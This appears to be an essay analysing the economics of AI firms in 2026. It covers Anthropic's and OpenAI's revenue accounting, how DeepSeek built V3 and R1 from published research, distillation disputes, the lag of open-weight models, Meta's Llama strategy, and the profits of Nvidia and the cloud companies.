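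Anthropic has since committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. The Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the amount due within 12 months at $70 billion. The agency also reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, not money Anthropic had spent.

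### Overtaking OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was higher than in all of 2025, and in the second quarter it exceeded OpenAI's.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
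| Anthropic's operating result | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | – |

The figure for OpenAI's second-quarter revenue comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), which cites a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources. Those sources said revenue had grown by 18%, which implies $5.7 billion in the first quarter. Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they appear in its filings. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, slightly more than the $16.8 billion in earlier press reports such as Wheatley's *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (2026).

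The comparison is not quite fair, because the companies count sales through cloud partners differently. Mills (2026) explains the difference in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, drawing on the accounting professor Francine McKenna. When a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude, Anthropic can record all $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Accounting rules allow both methods, and the choice depends partly on who controls the relationship with the customer.

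The choice of accounting method changes revenue but not profit. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20, and the AI company's other costs are $60. Profit is $20 under both methods, but revenue is $100 under one and $80 under the other. A company using the second method looks smaller and has a higher profit margin (25% rather than 20%), although the business is the same.

This also explains the conflicting figures for OpenAI. In September 2026 several outlets gave its annualized revenue as $68 billion or $70 billion, and in October the *Financial Times* put it at about $50 billion. Wheatley calls the higher figure a miscalculation, but Mills found that OpenAI had included its partners' share so that investors could compare the figure with Anthropic's. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reports that a person familiar with the matter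 told CNBC much the same, which makes Mills's explanation more likely. The $50 billion is therefore OpenAI's revenue by its own accounting, and the $70 billion is an estimate by Anthropic's method.

Anthropic still led in the second quarter after this adjustment. Raising OpenAI's $6.7 billion in the same proportion, from 50 to 70, gives $9.4 billion, well below Anthropic's $11.6 billion. Partner sales would have had to add more than 70% to OpenAI's figure to close the gap. But by the end of September the two were almost level, with Anthropic's run rate at about $71 billion and OpenAI's, calculated the same way, at $68 billion to $70 billion. OpenAI had told investors that its growth sped up after it launched new models in July.

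At the end of October, Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares this with the roughly $70 billion that OpenAI was approaching in late November. If the $70 billion follows OpenAI's own accounting, OpenAI's revenue had risen by 40% in two months and may have overtaken Anthropic's on a like-for-like basis. If it includes the partners' share, OpenAI's revenue had hardly grown since September. Investors seem to value the two companies about equally. Anthropic listed its shares in mid-November and was worth about $1.2 trillion the following week, while OpenAI's last private investors had valued it at $1.25 trillion.

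### What a run rate leaves out

Run rates suit companies that are growing quickly, because last year's revenue says little about their present size. But they are easy to mistake for money already earned. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. If it had grown at a constant percentage rate, the year's revenue would have been

(9 − 1) / ln 9 = $3.6 billion

The actual figure was $4.6 billion, so Anthropic must have grown faster than that early in the year. Over the year, it earned only about half its December run rate.

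Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, explains how Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate. It multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees. Suppose customers had paid $5 billion for usage and $1.33 billion for subscriptions. The run rate would be $65 billion plus $16 billion, or $81 billion. If usage then fell by 10% over a holiday, the run rate would drop to $74.5 billion, even if every customer came back in January.

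Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is only about $68 billion, but that figure averages July, August and September, while the $81 billion run rate reflects October alone. Anthropic cautions that nobody has independently verified its run rate, which may include fees from customers it later finds to have broken its rules.

### Slower growth

Anthropic warns in its filing that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply. Some slowing was inevitable, since revenue could not keep more than doubling every three months. But growth also slowed in dollars, from a $6.8 billion increase in revenue in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

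Price cuts account for little of the slowdown in Anthropic's growth. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and discounts in contracts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been 52% instead of 47% if usage had stayed the same, though customers might have used Claude less at the old prices.

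Mowshowitz puts more weight on the models. He writes that many users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, that Anthropic's data retention rules put some customers off its Fable model, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that business use dips in the summer. If he is right about the models, Anthropic's lead was as vulnerable to a rival's next release as OpenAI's had been after GPT-4.

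Anthropic's run rate grew by about 14% in October, up from an average of about 4.5% a month in August and September, based on the $65 billion that You and Bye give for the end of July. One strong month does not show that rapid growth has resumed. A bad year would also be harder for Anthropic to withstand than before, because it must spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure within 12 months, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. It had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could survive a pause in growth, though not indefinitely.

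Anthropic's plan for staying ahead could make expertise like its founders' less scarce. Mowshowitz says the company's core strategy is to use AI to develop better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if that strategy fails. In the November version of its filing, Anthropic adds that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. If models take over much of the work of designing and training their successors, a laboratory would depend less on hiring people like Shazeer and more on having the best model and enough chips to run it.

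## DeepSeek and Meta: what followers can build from published research

Google paid billions of dollars to bring back Noam Shazeer, but anyone can read his published research for free. DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, built on such research. In December 2024 and January 2025 it released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American models of the time, and it published papers explaining how it had made them. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had spent the previous two years giving away its Llama models for others to build on.

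### What went into V3

Most of the techniques in DeepSeek-V3 appear in earlier papers, many of them from American companies. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) cites these papers and describes what DeepSeek changed.

| Part of V3 | Earlier published work | What DeepSeek added |
|---|---|---|
| Basic design | Google's transformer | Nothing essential |
| Mixture of experts | Google papers from 2017 onwards | Smaller experts, and a new way to share work among them |
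| Attention | Google's transformer | Compressed keys and values, first used in its own V2 model |
| Predicting several tokens ahead | Work by Meta researchers | A version that predicts the extra tokens in sequence |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Work at Microsoft, Nvidia and elsewhere | Finer control of rounding errors, and a test on a very large model |
| Splitting training across chips | Work at Microsoft and elsewhere | A schedule that lets chips calculate and exchange data at once |

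The mixture of experts lowered the cost the most. An ordinary transformer uses all its weights to process each token. A mixture of experts replaces part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for each token. Shazeer led the 2017 Google paper that applied this idea to large language models.

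A router tends to send too much work to a few experts and leave others idle. The usual remedy penalises uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small bonus to each expert's score when the router chooses between them. After each training step, it lowers the bonus of overused experts and raises that of underused ones. Anyone who has read about this method can copy it.

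DeepSeek also had to work around the slow data exchange between its chips. It used Nvidia's H800, a version made for the Chinese market that Nvidia had slowed to comply with US export rules. Without changes, training V3 would have taken about as much time for communication between chips as for calculation. DeepSeek's engineers made the two run at the same time, and sent each token to experts on no more than four machines. American laboratories had less need to solve this problem, so DeepSeek had less of their work to draw on.

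### What the $5.6 million paid for

V3 became famous for its low cost. The main training run took 2.664 million GPU-hours (one hour of work by one chip), or 180,000 for each trillion of its 14.8 trillion tokens. Training on longer texts took another 119,000 hours and the final adjustments 5,000. DeepSeek assumed that renting a chip costs $2 an hour, so

2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The main run lasted about 54 days on 2,048 chips. The figures are consistent with one another, though at $3 per chip-hour the total would have been $8.4 million.

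DeepSeek states that the $5.6 million total leaves out its earlier research and its experiments with designs, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of serving users. DeepSeek also needed a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would have cost $61 million at $30,000 each, a round number for illustration. The $5.6 million is therefore the cost of one successful training run by a company that had already worked out its design and methods.

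Even so, V3 was cheap to train. Google's Gemini Ultra, a year earlier, cost an estimated $130 million, 23 times as much as V3, and that figure also covers only computing for training. At six operations per active weight for each token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times as many as GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ for the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek used about a sixth of that computation 21 months later to train a model that beat GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, on many tests.

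### How DeepSeek taught R1 to reason

DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1 and hid most of the model's reasoning from users, but competitors could see from the preview that the approach worked and was worth trying.

The method that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe is surprisingly simple. They started from V3 before its final adjustments and gave it problems with answers that a computer could check, such as mathematics and programming. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. A rule scored each one, and training made the better answers more likely, using the formula

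advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

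This procedure raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9% without any human examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced output that mixed languages and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples, trained the model on about 800,000 selected answers, and then ran more reinforcement learning.

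| Test | OpenAI's o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 nearly matched o1 on tasks whose answers a computer could check, but was well behind on factual knowledge, which training in reasoning does little to improve. The reasoning training cost $294,000 at the same assumed rental price, excluding the cost of V3 and some experiments with a smaller model.

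DeepSeek simplified a training method that OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and later used for InstructGPT, and the result rivalled a method OpenAI had kept secret. The older method needs a second model, usually about as big as the one being trained, to estimate how well an answer is going. DeepSeek dropped the second model and instead compared the answers with one another.

DeepSeek gave away R1's weights under a licence that allows commercial use. It also released six smaller models, which it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's answers.

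### Why few readers could have done the same

Thousands of people read the papers that DeepSeek relied on, but very few could have built V3. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained why in 1990 with the idea of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise and apply what others discover. They argued that this ability depends on related knowledge the firm already has, much of it from its own research. That knowledge also makes it easier to absorb more, so a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to notice the advances it has missed.

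DeepSeek fits this account well. High-Flyer had bought thousands of AI chips before the United States restricted their export. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own training software from scratch, and they had tested the compressed attention and the smaller experts in V2 before using them in V3. The $5.6 million leaves out most of this spending, without which DeepSeek could not have come close to building V3 from published papers.

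Cohen and Levinthal also concluded that if a firm must do research to learn from others, having more to learn from them gives it a reason to do more research. This differs from economists' usual expectation that a firm will do less research when rivals can easily use the results.

Money and chips do not guarantee absorptive capacity either. Meta had far more of both than DeepSeek, but its Llama 4 models fell short of expectations, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes. They came out in April 2025, a few months after V3 and R1.

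### Papers, weights, answers and people

Papers give followers ideas and some evidence that the ideas work, but usually leave out the training data, the failed experiments and many small decisions. A company can prevent followers from building on its research by not publishing it. Patents could also prevent this, but so far they have done little to slow followers in this field.

Downloadable weights are much more useful to a company that wants a working model, because somebody else has already paid for the training. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* that the model-sharing site Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published variants of Qwen alone by August 2026. But a company cannot learn from weights how to train the next generation. A developer that wants to keep its weights private has to decide before releasing them, because, as *International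 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, nobody can recall weights once people have copied them.

Distillation works even when a company publishes neither papers nor weights, because it still has to show customers its model's answers. In March 2023, Stanford University researchers used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples of following instructions, then trained a small Llama model on them, all for less than $600. DeepSeek tested distillation on reasoning by training the same small Qwen model, with 32 billion weights, in two ways. The model scored 47% on AIME 2024 when trained by trial and error on problems, as R1-Zero had been, and 72.6% when trained on R1's answers, which also took less computing power.

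How much V3 and R1 owed to OpenAI's models is still disputed. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. *DeepSeek-R1* replies that V3's main training used ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models unintentionally. This reply covers only the main training, not the later adjustments.

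The dispute grew in 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its small models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, so the accusation does little to explain how DeepSeek caught up in 2024. Google made a similar complaint about someone who sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, according to Fast Company Middle East.

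Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate way for laboratories to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to rivals distilling its models in breach of its terms of service and its ban on use from China. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long debate over where standard practice ends and fraud begins. A laboratory can close suspicious accounts, limit how much each customer may use, and hide its model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. But a distiller's requests can look much like a busy customer's, so limits tight enough to stop distillers would also annoy legitimate customers.

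Companies can gain the tacit knowledge that papers leave out by hiring researchers who have it. In 2025, after Llama 4, Meta offered some researchers at OpenAI, Google and other laboratories pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars or more. It also spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of its AI work. This spending suggests that Meta thought published research was not enough. By contrast, a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China. Employers can make poaching harder with higher pay and, where the law allows, contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor.

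None of this knowledge is much use without chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, combined. For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to import. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule limits what followers can do with research that is already public.

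### The falling cost of an old model

A model gets cheaper to reproduce every year. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He trained an equivalent model for $672 in July 2024 and for about $73 in early 2026. Faster chips, better software and better data cut the cost nearly 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

GPT-2 is a poor guide to the cost of competing, because nobody would pay for it now. A follower needs to know how soon it can match a model that customers still want.

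### How many months behind

The measured gap between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average between January and May 2026. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates of the lag are similar for open-weight models and Chinese models.

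CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It chose its tests beforehand and included some that had never been public. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about two months behind. V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems in one mathematics contest, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

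In CAISI's overall ratings, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

CAISI's result is more convincing than DeepSeek's, since a developer may train for well-known tests, on purpose or not, and will prefer to publish good results. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to lead, but it confirmed one of DeepSeek's scores and found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Across the seven, V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more.

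Several other estimates concern cybersecurity. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares it with AISI's estimate of six to ten months for most of 2025. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's ability to find software flaws, looks at when models first found them in practice.

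| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, V4 Pro only | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *SoK*, November 2026 | Finding and confirming software flaws | At most 10 to 14 months |

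The lag seems shortest on broad public benchmarks and longest on practical work. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, performed well below the newest leading models on tasks such as exploiting software flaws.

The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks a single trend line is misleading because the gap moves in cycles. A leading laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, such as reasoning models or agents. Others then work out what it did and catch up, until the next advance. This could explain why the estimates neither shrink to nothing nor grow steadily. An average also hides how long the leader has the newest kind of product to itself, which is what matters most to the leader.

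A lead of a few months can be worth a great deal. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $23 billion in four months and $45 billion in eight. Not all of that income depends on being ahead, but a customer who saves an engineer's time with the best model has little reason to wait for a cheaper one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. The leaders have kept growing at such prices, which is good evidence that many customers still think their models are worth the extra money.

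### Computing power or secret technique

If the leaders owe their position to secret methods, followers will catch up as the secrets leak. If they owe it to computing power, followers will need more chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

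ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log(computation) + period effect + company effect + remainder

where y is a model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The period effect captures progress that everyone shares, and the company effect captures what one developer does better than others year after year.

Ten times as much computation adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a model's score, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The best models' computation grew about 5,000-fold over the period, which adds 2.9. Shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computation, which adds only 0.7. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to computing power.

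Technique matters much more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell by a factor of 50. Some developers were far more efficient than others, and even within one company, the most efficient models got about 40 times as much from their computation as the least efficient. So a company's know-how does not carry over reliably even to its own next model.

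The company effects called "secret sauce" are hard to interpret because some of what looks like secret technique is probably distillation. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used computation 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. But Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that OpenAI's models had written.

The study also ends just as reasoning models were arriving, and Epoch AI's more recent figures include an exception to the study's main finding. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took an estimated 120 times as much computation to train as DeepSeek's V3.2, which came out five months later. The two models score 147.4 and 146.5 on Epoch AI's index, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI calls its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but the estimate would have to be many times too high for the exception to disappear.

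The two results are compatible if leading takes more computing power than following. A laboratory seems to need more computing power than anyone has used before to build a model that can do something new. A skilled follower can reproduce that ability some months later by drawing on the ideas, and perhaps the model's answers, that the leader's spending produced. A chip shortage would then keep DeepSeek from taking the lead but not from staying close behind.

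### Why Meta gave Llama away

Meta released the first Llama models in February 2023 to researchers who applied for them. Someone leaked the weights online within about a week. That July, Meta made Llama 2 free for most commercial uses, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users, including its largest rivals, needed its permission.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave his reasons for releasing Llama openly in a public letter in July 2024. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a competitor in the same way for AI. He also expected that if many developers used Llama, their improvements and tools would make it better and cheaper to run. Meta gave up little by releasing it because, unlike OpenAI, it did not sell access to models.

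This strategy makes sense under Teece's theory. Meta's income comes from advertising on social networks that billions of people use, and those networks are its complementary assets. Such a company benefits when good models are cheap, because it can use them in its own products while rivals that depend on selling models earn less. Azoulay and colleagues expected a few large companies to dominate the market through their control of such assets, and suggested that the best hope for an open market was a "rogue" technology giant that used openness to compete against the others. They had Meta in mind, but doubted that its commitment to openness would last.

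Meta counted a billion downloads of Llama by March 2025, although one developer can download a model many times. When DeepSeek used Llama for two of its distilled models, the policy worked as Zuckerberg intended, because Meta could use the improved versions too. But Meta also helped a competitor.

Meta's direct commercial return from Llama appears to have been small. Court documents made public in 2025 showed that Meta took a share of what some cloud companies earned from hosting Llama, but Meta has not reported Llama's revenue separately. Any benefit to its advertising cannot be separated from other influences on ad sales.

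Meta has since stopped giving away its best model, once it had one close to the front. Xu and colleagues note that Meta introduced Muse Spark in its own apps and through an API in April 2026 without releasing the weights. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, one point below the model OpenAI had released a month before.

Other companies also withhold the weights of their best models. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2, but the larger one scored nine points below GPT-5, which came out the same week. Alibaba, which gives away many Qwen models, has offered some of the strongest only through an API.

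### Google's "no moat" memo

The Llama leak alarmed at least one engineer at Google, whose internal memo, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", appeared online in May 2023. A moat, in business slang, is whatever protects a company from competitors. The engineer noted that outsiders had improved the leaked model within weeks and at very low cost. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the engineer predicted that the big companies with secret models would lose to nimbler open-source developers.

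The technical half of the forecast has held up well. Open-weight models have stayed within months of the leading models, and secrecy has not stopped followers from competing. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East in 2026 that "the moat is shrinking".

The memo's commercial prediction has been wrong so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept their models closed and have grown greatly since. At the end of 2025, closed models still processed most of the tokens on OpenRouter, despite their higher prices. The memo underestimated how much customers would pay for a lead of a few months, and how well a familiar app or a cloud contract would protect a company even when others could match its technology.

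The memo was also wrong about who the open developers would be. Adjusting a finished model is cheap, but somebody has to train it first, and well-funded companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have done that. Azoulay and colleagues were more accurate about the need for large resources. However, they expected newcomers to end up building applications on other companies' models, and several have trained competitive models of their own.

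### When openness pays

Xu and colleagues offer a more general explanation of how open a developer chooses to be. In their mathematical model, a developer sells access to its AI model to a deployer, a company that adapts it for users. Later a competitor arrives with a rival model. Openness, which ranges from good documentation to downloadable weights, makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt. It also makes switching to the rival easier, because the deployer can reuse some of what it has learned from public materials. But the deployer also gains experience that is useful only with the first model, which gives it a reason to stay.

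The best policy depends on how much this experience is worth.

| Value of the deployer's experience | Best policy for the developer | Does the deployer stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Full openness and a high price ("Harvest") | No |
| Middling | Limited openness and a high price ("Defend") | Yes |
| High | More openness, though not full, and a low price ("Dominate") | Yes |

A developer has the most reason to be secretive when it can only barely keep its customers. If it expects to lose them anyway, it may as well be open about its research and charge what it can until they leave.

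A law that required full openness could therefore do harm. A developer that had been charging a low price to win loyalty would no longer expect to keep its customers, so it would raise the price. Deployers might then adapt the model less, despite the greater openness. This "openness trap" can disappear if the deployer's experience is useful with any model. The frequent switching on OpenRouter suggests that much of this experience does carry over between models, at least for small software companies.

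The theory fits Alibaba, which gives away Qwen and charges for running it, better than Meta, which charged nothing for Llama and wanted cheap models to support another business. The theory also treats the quality of the underlying AI as fixed, so it cannot explain why companies stop releasing their models openly as those models get closer to the best available.

### Why laboratories publish less

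In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer looked at which companies' patents cited about 800,000 scientific papers that American companies published from 1980 to 2015. Companies went on to produce more research when their own inventions drew on it, and less when their rivals drew on it.

Measuring research by counting publications makes it hard to tell whether a company is doing less science or only publishing less of it. In AI, the leading laboratories have spent more on research every year while describing less of it.

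OpenAI left the model's size, data and training method out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 had included all three. Google also became more restrictive. In February 2023, Jeff Dean told staff that the company would hold back papers until it had used the work in products, *The Washington Post* reported. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. Epoch AI has estimates of the computation used to train several open-weight models from the end of 2025, including DeepSeek's V3.2, but lists the figure as unknown for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

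The timing of Google's turn to secrecy fits the findings of Arora and colleagues better than it fits OpenAI's safety argument. Google published freely for years while other companies' use of its research cost it almost nothing. It became secretive within months of ChatGPT's release, when one of those companies first threatened its main business. OpenAI's argument may still be sincere, since published methods also help people who would misuse them.

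DeepSeek's openness makes sense for the same reason. In early 2025 it had few paying customers to lose, and publishing brought it fame, outside improvements and a way to undercut American companies' prices. It also helped DeepSeek recruit, because researchers like to be known for their work. Those benefits shrink as a company gains customers, and Meta and Alibaba have already begun to hold back their best models. If DeepSeek does the same, later followers will have less published work to build on.

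## Nvidia and the cloud companies: who earned the profits

AI developers need chips whether or not they publish their methods. Nvidia and the cloud companies supply most of those chips and earn far more than any developer. Teece's theory predicts that when a technology is easy to imitate, the owners of the scarce assets needed to exploit it will earn more than its developers.

### Profits along the supply chain

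The latest quarterly results allow a fairly direct comparison.

| Company or division | Quarter ending | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 30 September 2026 | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 39% |
| Google Cloud | 30 September 2026 | $30.7 billion | $11.1 billion | 36% |
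| Microsoft's Agents and Infra division | 30 September 2026 | $76.8 billion | $40.6 billion | 53% |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
| OpenAI | 30 September 2026 | $10.0 billion | −$13.5 billion | −135% |

Nvidia's operating profit was almost three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. The figures for Nvidia and AWS come from the published results of Nvidia and Amazon (2026).

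Microsoft's margin is not comparable with the others because its Agents and Infra division includes the Microsoft 365 office software as well as Azure, its cloud service (Microsoft, *FY27 Q1*). *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (杨, 2026) gives the division's operating profit, but Microsoft does not publish a profit for Azure alone. Azure's revenue was $33.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

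The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. OpenAI told investors its operating loss was $10.9 billion, but 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that this figure excluded $2.6 billion in share-based pay. Nvidia and Anthropic count such pay as a cost, so OpenAI's comparable loss is $13.5 billion.

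The results broadly support Teece, though they exaggerate the difference between suppliers and developers. AWS was very profitable before ChatGPT existed, and much of its income is still unrelated to AI. Developers also spend heavily on models they are not yet selling, so a developer can lose money overall even if it sells answers at a profit. Investors value Anthropic and OpenAI at well over $1 trillion each, which makes sense only if they expect large profits later.

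Operating profit also makes the cloud companies look better off than they are, because they pay the chipmaker up front but spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it. A $30,000 chip adds $6,000 a year to expenses if it lasts five years, but $10,000 a year if it is obsolete after three. Amazon's free cash flow was −$42.4 billion over the 12 months to September, mainly because it bought so much equipment. Nvidia, by contrast, returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in a single quarter.

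### Why Nvidia was hard to copy

In Teece's theory, Nvidia's chips are a scarce complementary asset for anyone who wants to use the transformer. They are also an innovation themselves, and one that is much harder to imitate than the transformer.

Nvidia's profits are partly due to its software. In 2007 it released CUDA, a set of tools that let programmers use its graphics chips for calculations other than graphics. AI researchers adopted CUDA, and over the years they wrote a lot of code for it and became experienced with it. A company that makes an equally fast chip still has to persuade customers to move that code and retrain their engineers. This switching cost matters less to the largest buyers, which can afford to rewrite their software.

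Nvidia also adapted its chips to the transformer. Its H100, announced in 2022, has circuits that switch to 8-bit numbers where a transformer works well enough at lower precision. An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, so the chip can move and multiply more of them in the same time. Nvidia also sells the fast connections between chips, which large models need because they do not fit on one chip. Its newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, connects 72 of its AI processors so they can work as one machine. The transformer suited Nvidia's chips from the start, and each new generation of chips has made it harder for other model designs to compete.

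Supply contracts give Nvidia a further advantage. It designs chips but relies on other companies to manufacture them and make their memory. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. The new total equals more than three years of Nvidia's production costs at the third quarter's rate. Securing supply first probably gives Nvidia a large advantage, because a rival with a good design still needs a factory to make it, although Lieberman doubted that taking scarce resources first often has this effect. The commitments would become a burden if demand fell.

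### What rival chips have changed

Google's chips, called TPUs, are the clearest challenge to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google develop them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, or as much as 2 million Nvidia H100s. Amazon also makes its own AI chips, and Anthropic uses chips from all three companies.

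So far this competition has not forced Nvidia to accept lower profits. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8%, slightly higher than a year earlier. The most likely explanation is a shortage. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so buyers who take every TPU they can get still want Nvidia's chips. Nvidia expects its gross margin to slip to 71% or 72% next quarter, which is still very high.

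Rival chips have made more difference to the companies that own them. Suppose a developer pays a cloud company $100 for computing, of which $40 (an invented figure) covers Nvidia chips. The cloud company keeps $39 as operating profit at AWS's average margin, and Nvidia keeps $27 of the $40 at its own margin. The remaining $34 pays for electricity, buildings, staff and chip production. If the cloud company can get equally good chips of its own design for $25, its profit rises to $54. It may earn less from large customers, who probably pay less than the average price, but using its own chips saves it just as much.

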